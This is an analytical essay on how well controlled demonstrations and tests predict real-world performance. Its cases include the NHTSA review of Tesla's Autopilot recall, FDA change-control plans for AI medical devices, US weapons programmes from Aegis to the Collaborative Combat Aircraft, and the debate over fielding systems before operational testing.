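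Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated crashes in which drivers had apparently failed to do so. *EA22002 Close Resume*, NHTSA's closing summary of the investigation, concludes that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in certain circumstances. Tesla had already recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to install a software update. Among other changes, the update enlarged the warnings, monitored drivers more closely just after they engaged Autopilot, and suspended the feature for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

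On 25 April 2024 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites concerns about crashes in updated cars and the results of the agency's preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla the following month, lists 20 such crashes. In nine, the car struck something in its path; in six, it lost grip on a slippery road; and in five, the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering while the speed control stayed on. All three types had appeared in the original investigation.

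Twenty crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash of the kinds it was meant to address, but not how many it did prevent. The remedy halved the number of crashes if the old software would have led to 40 over the same distance, but did not reduce it if the old software would have led to 20. The season also matters, because the updated cars had been on the road mainly in winter and early spring, when slippery roads are more common. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the remedy.

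The regulator's test centre covered the cabin camera and compared when the warnings began before and after the update. It could not identify a difference. This result was preliminary and came from one condition, and the update may have made more difference with the camera uncovered. But covering the camera was a sensible test, since the recall was about misuse.

Part of the remedy depended on drivers choosing to use it. Tesla added an option to engage Autopilot with one pull of a stalk instead of two. With this setting on, accidentally overriding the steering would also switch off the speed control, and the car would slow down noticeably. On cars already in service, the setting was off unless the owner turned it on in a menu, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while the car was moving. Crashes in cars with the setting off don't show whether it works, so NHTSA asked for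 the weekly number of cars with it on.

Tesla had meanwhile changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring in the remedy. It had also sent out updates, outside the recall, to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. Each change produced another revised system, so a fall in crashes could be due to any of them. NHTSA asked Tesla what reduction it had predicted from the changes and whether it had evaluated them with human participants. Ideally, Tesla would have had the answers before it released the update.

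NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (January 2026) shows that Tesla had installed the software remedy in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8%. This is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers pay more attention after the update.

NHTSA sometimes accepts repairs made this way. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the incidents were mostly minor, low-speed collisions with no known injuries, and that Tesla had issued several updates to improve obstacle detection. The regulator cited the fixes and the low frequency and severity of the incidents, and added that closing the case did not mean there was no defect. It seems reasonable to require less evidence for a repair when a failure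 would cause minor property damage than when it could kill someone.

### Agreeing on the tests before the change

A manufacturer that retrains its model every month cannot wait for a new regulatory review each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

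Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding. According to the December 2024 edition, a plan has three parts. The description of modifications states what the manufacturer intends to change, the modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and release each change, and the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

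IMDRF published its principles for such plans in August 2026 to bring national approaches closer together. A plan may cover only changes within the device's original intended purpose. For example, a manufacturer could retrain a model on newer data so that it serves more of the patients for whom it was already intended. The acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and the manufacturer must have a way to prevent changes that fail them from reaching users. Regulators will usually have to authorise any revision of the plan. The forum's document creates no legal duties, and some countries may not accept these plans.

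The manufacturer thus commits to a standard before it knows the results, but the plan works only if its criteria are good. If the army adopted such a plan for the aid but required only 92% accuracy on 1,000 cases, the revision with 20 negative flips would pass. A better plan would also set a minimum accuracy for each kind of terrain and light, cap the negative flip rate, and list cases that no new version may get wrong.

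Small losses can also accumulate over many updates. If each new version is allowed to be half a point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by five points without any version failing its test. The manufacturer should therefore compare every version with both the one before it and the one the regulator first authorised. IMDRF's principles likewise provide for testing changes in aggregate as well as one at a time. A manufacturer could also train several candidate models and release whichever happened to pass, so the plan should limit the number of attempts.

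The plans suit changes that a manufacturer can specify in advance. They are harder to apply to generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a device that uses generative AI can change through its underlying model, its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves or its safety filters. In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on how to evaluate these devices before release and monitor them afterwards, with comments due by 19 October (FDA, 2026). Mondaq reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market and rely more on monitoring in use.

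## Systems bought or fielded on controlled demonstrations

The FDA can hold a manufacturer to tests that it agreed to before changing a device. Officials in American weapon programmes have often committed to a system while most of the evidence for it came from demonstrations. GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (June 1985) found that when the Pentagon developed and produced a major weapon at the same time, it typically began production before the planned operational tests. Five programmes, from a 1980s warship to a drone now in production, show how such commitments can turn out.

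### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

Aegis combines radar, computers and missiles to defend a group of ships against many aircraft and missiles at once. The Navy began buying it before anyone had operated a complete system at sea. GAO's *Opportunities for Improving Management of the Navy's Aegis Cruiser Program* (February 1981) reports that Navy officials were confident that live tracking and simulator-assisted tests proved Aegis could handle the threat. The Navy had already bought systems for two cruisers, and that year's budget paid for two more.

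GAO was more worried about whether ships could keep Aegis running. The Navy and its main contractor had studied the availability of separate subsystems but never of the whole system. Subsystem figures can badly overstate how often the whole system will work. If a ship needs ten subsystems, and each works 95% of the time and fails independently of the others, all ten will work at the same time only about 60% of the time.

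The first Aegis cruiser, the USS Ticonderoga, joined the fleet in January 1983 and fired at target drones in trials that year and the next. It did poorly in an early trial, and Navy officials blamed a badly trained crew. It did far better in a later trial, which was fairly demanding because it included jamming and simultaneous attacks. One drone still got through after crossing the beams of several jammers amid heavy chaff, the metal strips that produce false radar echoes. If training explained the improvement, the better score applied only to ships with equally well-trained crews.

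Critics in Congress, including Representative Denny Smith, still thought the trials too easy, and they had a good argument about the targets. GAO told a Senate committee in June 1983 that the services had no aerial target that could realistically imitate the Soviet Union's supersonic low-altitude anti-ship missile. GAO had also recommended that the Secretary of Defense monitor a Navy proposal to modify an existing target so that it could test Aegis fully. The Pentagon's inspector general found in January 1985 that the department had complied, meaning that officials had reviewed the proposal. The finding did not show that Aegis had defeated the modified target.

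The Navy went ahead, eventually built 27 Aegis cruisers, and also chose the system for its new DDG-51 destroyers. The destroyers' version was one of six systems in GAO's 1988 review of operational tests. GAO withheld the details as classified, but some of its published findings covered all six systems. In every case, testers had failed in some significant way to stress the equipment realistically, and the service's test agency had drawn conclusions that were unsupported by the evidence or needed more qualification. GAO found no evidence that DOT&E had influenced the Aegis production decision, except by supporting it.

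On 3 July 1988, about three weeks before that review came out, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain had only a few minutes to decide what the aircraft was.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's recordings contradicted both reports. The investigators thought an operator had probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft at the airport, and they attributed the crew's errors to stress and to their expectation of an attack.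 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that the equipment had worked as designed, but wanted its displays improved.

The dispute over the trials had mainly been about whether Aegis could hit difficult targets. Counting only the drones destroyed cannot reveal the kind of error the Vincennes crew made, because a crew that fired at everything would get a perfect score. To detect that error, testers would have had to send neutral aircraft towards the ship while the crew was busy with another fight, and count holding fire as a success.

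Later combat provided more favorable evidence of the system's ability to intercept. From October 2023, Aegis destroyers in the Red Sea shot down many of the missiles and drones that Houthi forces launched from Yemen. Their software and missiles had by then been upgraded for decades, so these interceptions do little to vindicate the 1984 trials. Identification was still a weakness. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18, although both aviators survived.

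### The Predator drone

Predator began as an Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, a type of Pentagon project that gave fairly mature technology to military users early so they could judge whether it was useful. The demonstration ran from January 1994 to June 1996. Predator appealed mainly because it could circle over an area for many hours and send back video.

The Predator demonstration was unusually realistic. From July 1995, a small military team with contractor support flew the drones over Bosnia, where commanders wanted the pictures for actual operations. The flights also exposed limits that might not have appeared on a test range. Two aircraft were lost in August 1995, and icing restricted flying in bad weather. But the demonstration was meant to show whether the drone was useful. It could not show whether ordinary squadrons could keep it flying, because a small team operated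 it with the manufacturer's help.

The Pentagon transferred Predator to the Air Force in 1996 and approved production the following year, but the Air Force did not run the main operational test until 2000. In October 2001, DOT&E reported that Predator was neither operationally effective nor operationally suitable. DOT&E criticised the drone's accuracy in locating targets, its communications, its performance in rain and other poor weather, its reliability and the design of its controls.

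DOT&E signed the report a few days before the United States began bombing Afghanistan. Predators flew there from the start of the war, and commanders soon wanted more of them than the Air Force could supply. The Air Force used them in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere until retiring them in March 2018.

Most of the testers' specific criticisms of Predator held up. In a 2003 study of drone reliability, the Pentagon gave Predator's rate of serious accidents as about 32 per 100,000 flight hours, roughly ten times that of the F-16 fighter. Predators also remained easy to shoot down, and an Iraqi fighter destroyed one in December 2002.

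The Predator that became famous was also a revised system, because the operational test had assessed it as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. The Air Force first fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator in February 2001, after that test. Armed Predators could attack targets themselves instead of waiting for another aircraft. In Afghanistan, they mostly faced opponents with few means of shooting them down.

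Commanders were also comparing Predator with what they already had, while DOT&E was judging it against its requirements and missions. A drone that is overhead only half the time still provides twelve hours of video a day to a commander who previously had none. If it crashes, the Air Force loses an expensive aircraft but no pilot. The testers described the aircraft's faults accurately, but their finding of "not effective" was a poor predictor of how much an army would value it.

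### The homeland missile interceptor

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is meant to protect the United States from a small number of long-range missiles. A rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where the vehicle separates, finds the incoming warhead and collides with it to destroy it.

Between October 1999 and December 2002, developers tried eight intercepts with a prototype kill vehicle, and five succeeded. These tests showed that a kill vehicle could hit a warhead in space. But they used a slower rocket than the planned booster, the target carried a transmitter that helped the system track it, and the flight paths were similar. Testers also knew roughly when the target would launch.

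The last of the eight attempts failed on 11 December 2002. Six days later, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would begin fielding the system in 2004. GAO warned in April 2004 that the system's effectiveness would be largely unproven when it went on alert. The first interceptor entered its silo in Alaska that July.

DOT&E's *FY 2005 Annual Report* (2005) records that the interceptor next failed to launch in two successive tests. Independent review teams found shortcomings in quality assurance. Flights of carefully built prototypes could give little warning of such faults in production interceptors.

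The fielded kill vehicle later hit its target in three tests between 2006 and 2008. By then the Missile Defense Agency was installing interceptors with a second version, which had not hit a target in any test. Both attempts with that version in 2010 failed. The agency traced the second failure to vibration that disturbed the guidance system in flight, a problem its ground tests had not revealed. The older version failed a test in July 2013, when the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. The second version did not hit a target until June 2014.

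In January 2016 the agency flew a kill vehicle with new thrusters designed to reduce the vibration, but did not attempt an intercept. DOT&E reported that the thrusters worked as commanded, which meant the repair had succeeded. It also reported that the kill vehicle suffered an unrelated anomaly, which needed investigating.

In the same report, DOT&E said the system had a "limited capability" against small numbers of simple long-range missiles from North Korea or Iran. It could not say much more with confidence because flight tests were rare and, for years, the agency had not accredited its computer models, meaning that nobody had formally established that they were good enough for assessing performance. DOT&E also wanted troops to operate in tests as they would in an attack.

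In May 2017, more than twelve years after the first interceptors went on alert, the agency first intercepted a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. It planned to replace the kill vehicles with a redesigned version, but the Pentagon cancelled that project in August 2019 because of design problems and later began work on a new interceptor.

Firing several interceptors at each warhead can partly make up for their unreliability. If each has a 50% chance of success and they fail independently, four of them have a 94% chance of stopping the warhead (1 − 0.5⁴). But interceptors of the same design may share a hidden defect that makes all four miss, in which case the 94% figure is far too high. The possibility of a shared defect makes it especially risky to install many copies of a design before testing it.

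The system has never been used against an enemy attack, so its performance in war is unknown. Its defenders can reasonably argue that a doubtful defence is better than none. That argument may justify fielding the system, but it does not make the early demonstrations good evidence that the fielded interceptors would work.

### The Army's IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, is a headset that shows soldiers maps, night vision and other information. Microsoft based it on its HoloLens. From 2018 the Army developed it through "soldier touch points", at which troops used prototypes in exercises and reported problems to the engineers.

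The exercises brought real users into development much earlier than usual, and some involved whole units in the field. But the developers were still changing the headset between events, and soldiers who liked a feature in a prototype would not necessarily prefer the finished headset to the equipment they already had.

In March 2021 the Army signed a production agreement for the headset worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. It had collected many soldiers' opinions at the touch points, but the Pentagon's inspector general pointed out in April 2022 that it had not defined how much user acceptance would be enough to justify the purchase. The inspector general warned that the Army could waste the money if soldiers did not want to use the headset.

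The Army ran its operational test of the first version in 2022. DOT&E's annual report for that year describes a live-fire exercise in which soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with IVAS than with their existing equipment. Most reported at least one physical symptom, and they complained about the headset's bulk, reliability, narrow field of view and performance in low light. Some of these problems become much more serious with time, as when a soldier who tolerates a heavy headset through a twenty-minute demonstration may take it off after three hours on patrol.

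The Army responded with version 1.2, which had a slimmer headset and a display that soldiers could flip up. In August 2023 two squads tried early prototypes at Fort Drum in New York. The Army reported that reliability, low-light performance and the shape of the headset had improved. These results were useful evidence about the main complaints and a sensible basis for continuing development. But a trial with two squads could not show how a battalion would fare with the headset over months of ordinary training, or whether soldiers would now shoot better with it than without it.

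GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Army's headset programme, with an estimated cost of $1.8 billion, had delivered no operational capability after three acquisition efforts since 2018. Programme officials told GAO that nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions had fallen short of soldiers' needs and would go into storage, although the Army might use some for tests. The Army now plans to start again with a new programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command.

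This outcome does not show that the Fort Drum trial was misleading, since an army can abandon a product because it is too expensive or a competitor offers something better. Version 1.2 may well have fixed much of what was wrong with the first headset. The thousands of stored headsets are a clearer lesson, because the Army bought them before establishing that soldiers would be better off wearing them.

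### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The two designs so far are the YFQ-42 from General Atomics and the YFQ-44 from Anduril. In June 2026 the Air Force gave both companies production contracts. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) quotes a goal of more than 150 aircraft before the end of the decade.

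The contracts came before either aircraft had fired a missile. The YFQ-44 fired its first in July, from under its wing, and the YFQ-42 in November, from an internal weapons bay. To prepare for the shots, the Air Force had flown the aircraft with inert missiles. Each aircraft fired at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert.

A shot like this can show whether an uncrewed jet releases a missile safely on command, and whether the missile clears the doors of the internal bay and passes through disturbed air without hitting the aircraft. Testers have good reason to try this first in empty airspace. But a digital target exists only as data, so no missile destroyed a real aircraft. The shots also provide little evidence on whether a pilot in a nearby fighter could direct the drone against an opponent who was manoeuvring and jamming the drone's radio links.

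An exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July came closer to ordinary use. The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to employ the drones, ran it in place of the usual flight-test teams. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that airmen refuelled YFQ-44s, loaded them with inert missiles and launched them again, to see what people and equipment a remote base would need. The drones also flew near crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios.

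Air Force operational testers watched and collected data. Their commander said such exercises could provide evidence for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. This is a form of integrated testing, but the unit's members are specialists who have helped develop the aircraft, so an ordinary squadron may find the same work harder.

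The next step is Emerald Flag, an exercise run from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two aircraft of each type flew from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base, also in Florida, at the start of December. The journey of about 1,785 miles tested range and planning, because the drones cannot refuel in the air and need special clearance to cross civilian airspace.

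Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, had said in September that this would be the first live attempt at a complete chain of action with the drones, and their first offensive mission with a mixed force of older and newer fighters. He expected the event to be small. He also said that learning whether pilots trusted the drones would be as valuable as learning whether the radio worked. However, pilots' trust will help only if the drones are reliable.

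The Air Force had published no results by 3 December. It told DefenseScoop that it would release only limited details after the event, and before the event it would not discuss the test plan or the outcomes it wanted. There are good security reasons for this, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether the drones met a standard that the Air Force set in advance. If the Air Force calls the exercise a success, that could mean that the drones helped the fighters win, or only that all four flew safely and stayed in contact.

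The production contracts could still be a good decision. Squadrons can train with the early aircraft, testers can test them, and the Air Force can change the software later. The risk depends on how many aircraft the Air Force buys before it knows the results. Trevithick and Altman report that it now wants at least 500 by 2032.

### Where the demonstrations predicted use

The demonstrations were most reliable as evidence about the functions they tested directly. Predator circled over Bosnia for hours and sent back video, and later did the same over Afghanistan. Aegis ships shot down drones in trials and, after many upgrades, missiles in the Red Sea. The early interceptor tests showed that a kill vehicle could hit a warhead.

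Controlled demonstrations were much less reliable guides to everything around the central technology than to the technology itself. The Vincennes crew had an accurate radar track but misread the situation. The production interceptors failed to launch in 2005. Soldiers wearing IVAS had more information but shot worse. In each case, an observer could have watched the central technology work without getting any warning of the failure.

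Realism in one respect also did not guarantee realism in others. The Bosnian flights involved a real mission, real weather and real enemies, which most operational tests cannot include, but they were weak evidence about maintenance because the contractor provided support. Ordinary soldiers took part in the IVAS touch points, but they were trying prototypes.

Predator shows that a deficient system can be worth having, but its success depended on conditions that may not hold for the other systems. Its opponents were weak, the Air Force could tolerate losing aircraft, and commanders had no good substitute. Soldiers already had an alternative to IVAS in their existing night-vision equipment, and they shot better with it in the live-fire exercise. Commanders could also learn Predator's limits through daily flights, whereas a missile interceptor may have to work the first time anyone uses it.

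A fair comparison with existing equipment is particularly valuable, but a service can make the comparison unfair. GAO's 1988 review of six programmes found that the services had tested the new system against an older one in three of them. Some left out measures on which the older system would have done better, or failed to compare the two on them. One service claimed "vast superiority" for a system that had proved superior in only two of five mission areas.

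### Why famous cases cannot give a failure rate

Of these five programmes, one has stored most of what it bought, one has a long record of failed tests, and one was involved in a disaster. This does not show that most systems bought on the basis of demonstrations go wrong, because these programmes are well known partly for being expensive or controversial, and auditors and journalists seldom investigate systems that work as promised.

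Suppose a country fields 200 systems after controlled demonstrations, and 20 of them fail. If investigators write about 80% of the failures and 5% of the successes, they will publish accounts of 16 failures and nine successes. Someone who reads all 25 accounts will find a failure rate of 64%, when the true rate is 10%.

Official reviews can have the same problem. GAO once analysed more than 60 cases in which earlier reports had raised concerns about operational testing, and found that in 32 of them the test had not adequately reproduced the operational environment. Because the sample left out tests that nobody had complained about, this shows that unrealistic conditions were common among troubled tests, but not that half of all operational tests were unrealistic.

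GAO's 1988 review was less exposed to this bias. GAO listed the ten major conventional systems that had reached the full-production decision within a set period, then chose six because they were recent and had missions in common. It did not choose them for their failures, so its finding that all six tests had serious weaknesses is more informative than a collection of scandals. But the sample was small, GAO limited its conclusion to similar systems, and it judged the quality of the tests, not how the weapons later performed.

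A list of deficient systems that later proved valuable can include only systems that were fielded, so it can also miss good ones that were cancelled. The Army cancelled its Aquila drone after poor results in operational testing, so nobody knows whether crews and commanders would have found a use for it, as they did for Predator.

To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need a list of every system fielded on the basis of controlled demonstrations, drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. They would record what each demonstration had shown and what would count as failure, then track every system in service, including those with uneventful records. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft could be added to such a list now, while its results are still unknown.

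## Fielding before operational testing is complete

Nobody has a reliable failure rate for systems fielded on the basis of controlled demonstrations, but officials still have to decide whether to wait for a full operational test. The Pentagon has recently favored fielding systems sooner. At the National War College in November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying, and Military Times (2026) quotes his main justification: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

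### The case for speed

Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that the Pentagon buys something that disappoints, and operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die because they lack what they need. Supporters of early fielding argue that a long test reduces the first risk but increases the second, because soldiers who fight during those months must use their old equipment. Suppose the revised image-recognition aid would help each of 200 crews find one more vehicle a week. If the army holds it back for a 26-week test, its crews will miss 5,200 vehicles they could have found.

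The Senate Appropriations Committee shares Hegseth's concern about delay. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that military operations in 2026 exposed a "lagging pace of acquisitions" and that the armed forces were slow to apply lessons from modern battlefields.

Supporters also argue that the army can learn things from use that it cannot learn from any test. If 200 crews each fly once on the first day, they make twenty times as many flights as the army made in its ten trials. They will meet weather and terrain that no planner thought to include. They will also meet an enemy who has seen the aid at work and started hiding vehicles from it, which cannot happen until the army fields it.

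The argument for early fielding is stronger for software because developers can correct it quickly. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, point out that the Navy has updated combat software during a deployment. Both are former directors of DOT&E, and they accept that a process that often takes years from idea to use cannot keep up with current technology. If a developer can repair a fault within a week of the first complaint, early fielding may expose crews to a few weeks of trouble but spare them a year of waiting.

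The United States has fielded equipment before operational testing was complete in wartime, although seldom without any testing. In its annual report for 2016, DOT&E said it had sent Congress more than 20 early fielding reports since 2009, on systems such as helicopter countermeasures, radios and ship-defence missiles. It based the reports on whatever data existed. The office said that when it found problems, the services either fixed them before deployment or told commanders about them.

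The best example is the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, which the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan to protect crews from roadside bombs. The programme office planned to test the vehicles only against explosives of the size specified in the written requirement, which were smaller than bombs already known to be there. DOT&E insisted on larger charges, and the tests revealed serious vulnerabilities and stark differences between versions of the vehicle. DOT&E immediately told commanders in the field, despite resistance from the Army. The programme office then designed and tested changes that mechanics could fit to vehicles already in the war zone. DOT&E judged that the new equipment and tactics had probably saved lives.

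The case supports fielding the new vehicles while testing them. Waiting for a complete set of tests would have kept soldiers in more vulnerable vehicles, but without realistic tests, crews would not have known which versions of the new ones protected them poorly.

### The case against

Hegseth's distinction between acquisition risk and operational risk works best when a bad purchase wastes only money. When new equipment fails in combat, the acquisition risk has become an operational one. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group that opposes the cuts to DOT&E, gives the example of the M16 rifle, which failed in combat after troops received it without adequate testing.

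Soldiers also bear risks that other people decide to accept. A soldier usually cannot refuse the equipment he is given, and he may not know which tests it skipped. If the army tells crews that the aid is untested over woodland, they can search woodland by eye, but if it tells them only that the aid succeeded in all ten trials, they will reasonably expect it to work there. Schmidt and Guertin warn of this kind of false confidence, and say that independent tests have repeatedly exposed critical flaws in systems that looked ready in a demonstration or a contractor's report.

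Faults also tend to cost more to repair after fielding. Suppose the developer could correct a badly placed switch on the control station for $50,000 before production. If 200 crews already have the station, refitting each one for $2,000 adds $400,000, and each crew loses its station during the refit. In 2016, DOT&E warned that any serious problem with a new radar would be hard to fix because the Navy had already installed it on an aircraft carrier, without an estimate of its reliability based on test data.

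Software is cheaper to change than hardware, but someone has to notice the fault first. A crew will notice a frozen display but usually won't know about a vehicle that both the detection aid and the operator missed. Each correction also needs regression tests. A developer who releases a new version every week may spend much of the time fixing faults introduced by the previous version.

The army could withdraw the aid if it disappointed, but armed forces seldom give up a system once they have committed to it. The Pentagon cancelled none of the 52 systems in the National Research Council's comparison described earlier, although half had missed their reliability thresholds. By the time the faults are clear, units have trained on the new equipment and may have disposed of the old, and withdrawing it would require the officials who approved it to admit a mistake. The Army did put its IVAS headsets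 into storage, but only after buying nearly 10,000.

Early fielding can even slow adoption. Schmidt and Guertin argue that commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. Their point fits the image-recognition aid, though as former directors of the office they could be expected to defend it. Crews switched off the first version within weeks. If the second version also disappoints them, many will ignore the third, however good it is.

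### How much delay testing causes

The argument for skipping or postponing tests depends partly on how much testing delays programmes. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) provides some of the best evidence. Congress had asked GAO to find out whether DOT&E's oversight was causing disputes that raised costs or delayed weapons.

GAO asked the armed services which programmes had had significant disputes with DOT&E over testing. Officials named 42 of the 454 programmes that DOT&E oversaw between fiscal 2010 and 2014, or about 9%. GAO then studied ten of the most serious disputes and found that DOT&E had valid and substantive concerns in all ten. It also found that most had been resolved in DOT&E's favour, or were likely to be, with limited effects on cost and schedule. In a few cases, officials conceded that the dispute had helped them, for instance by reducing the amount of testing.

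Three of the ten disputes had large actual or potential effects:

- The Navy resisted equipping an uncrewed test ship with the radar and combat system planned for its new destroyers. Using such a ship would add an estimated $320 million to $470 million, although DOT&E thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment.
- Disagreement over the electronic threats needed to test the F-35 fighter also led to hundreds of millions of dollars in additional costs.
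- The Navy wanted to postpone a trial that sets off an explosion near a new aircraft carrier to see what the shock damages. The trial could delay the carrier's deployment by one to six months. Moving it to the next carrier, as the Navy first proposed, would have delayed the findings by five to seven years.

These sums are large but unusual. GAO cites a 2011 DOT&E study of 78 programmes, which found that operational testing added about 1% on average to acquisition costs. DOT&E had an interest in a low figure, but the Under Secretary responsible for acquisition, whose own programmes had complained about testers, commissioned an independent assessment the same year. It found no significant evidence that testers typically caused unplanned costs or delays.

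Programme managers still had reason to be frustrated. Operational testing comes late, when most of the development money has been spent, so even 1% of the total can be a large part of that year's budget. Some officials also told GAO that DOT&E's staff would agree to a test plan and their superiors would then reject it. However, outright refusals were rare. Over the five years, DOT&E approved 620 test plans and strategies and disapproved 14.

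GAO's review found that disputes over testing rarely caused serious delays, but disputes are only one source of delay. A programme office that agrees with DOT&E about everything may still wait months for a test range and months more for the report. The review therefore does not show how much sooner the services could have fielded their systems without operational testing. Some of the remaining delay also comes from fixing the problems that tests find, and skipping the tests would only postpone that work.

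### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025, ten years after that review, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate any work that the law did not require or that duplicated work elsewhere. According to Military Times, his order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, with projected savings of $300 million a year.

The office has since regained some of its posts. It had 45 in January 2026, little more than a third of the original number, according to GAO's June 2026 review of the reorganisation. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Not all of that drop was due to the cuts, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight.

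Even with the shorter list, the office had nearly four programmes for each civilian post, compared with about two before. This measure is crude because it counts administrative staff and leaves out military officers. But staff also told the auditors that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know well. For about two months they had trouble getting test data because the contractor that managed it had been ordered to stop work. They also had less of the secure space needed for classified work.

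Programmes on the fast "middle tier" route may now escape scrutiny most easily, because the law does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee them. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes, but Military Times reports that only 15 of roughly 110 were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. DOT&E's staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require the oversight.

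GAO concluded that the reductions limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. GAO's warning about undocumented shortfalls, mentioned earlier, came from the office's staff and describes a risk. It deserves weight because the staff know the work, although they are not neutral, having just lost most of their colleagues. No case of harm has been confirmed, but this is only slightly reassuring, because weapons take years to reach wide use and the office that would normally document such a shortfall has lost most of its staff.

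The reorganisation may have had some benefits. GAO found that it streamlined some processes, and the office created a new group for space and strategic weapons. Its cyber group had nine posts in January 2026, only one fewer than before the cuts. But Congress had ordered a report on how the changes affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. The office had not submitted it as of May.

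### The removal of public test reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's identity card for authorised personnel. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026).

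That concern is reasonable in principle, since facts that are harmless separately can reveal a weakness when combined. But the reports had been public for years, so any foreign government that wanted them had ample time to copy them. The restriction can protect future reports much more than old ones.

Critics also say that it is illegal. In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite the requirement that DOT&E give Congress an unclassified version of its report, free of distribution controls (Senator Warren's office, 2026). POGO adds that another law requires the Pentagon to make such reports public. The legislators asked Hegseth to restore them and to answer 26 questions about the office by 26 August.

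At first, the Pentagon removed only the links to the files. POGO found on 17 August that the files themselves were still on the Pentagon's website, and it has since posted copies on its own site. There has been no public sign since then that the Pentagon has reversed the decision.

The restriction will make it harder for journalists and independent researchers to check what the Pentagon says about a new weapon. Service members with the card can still look up the weapon's known faults, and legislators will still receive the reports. These reports provide much of the public evidence on how controlled tests differ from use, including DOT&E's figures on how many systems met their reliability thresholds.

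### Weighing delay against a hidden fault

Whether to field a system before its operational test depends on how likely a serious fault is, how much harm it would do, how likely the test is to find it, and what would be lost by waiting. A simple calculation combines these factors.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the revised aid has a serious fault. If the army fields a faulty aid to every crew, the harm is 100 units, on a scale that lets the army compare lost lives, failed missions and money. An operational test costs 2 units and delays fielding, which does another 15 units of harm. If the fault exists, the test has a 70% chance of finding it, and repairs are free.

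If the army fields the aid at once, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100, or 30. If it tests first, it loses 17 to the test and the delay, and it still has a 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, chance of fielding a faulty aid, which adds an expected loss of 0.09 × 100, or 9. The total is 26, so testing first is slightly better.

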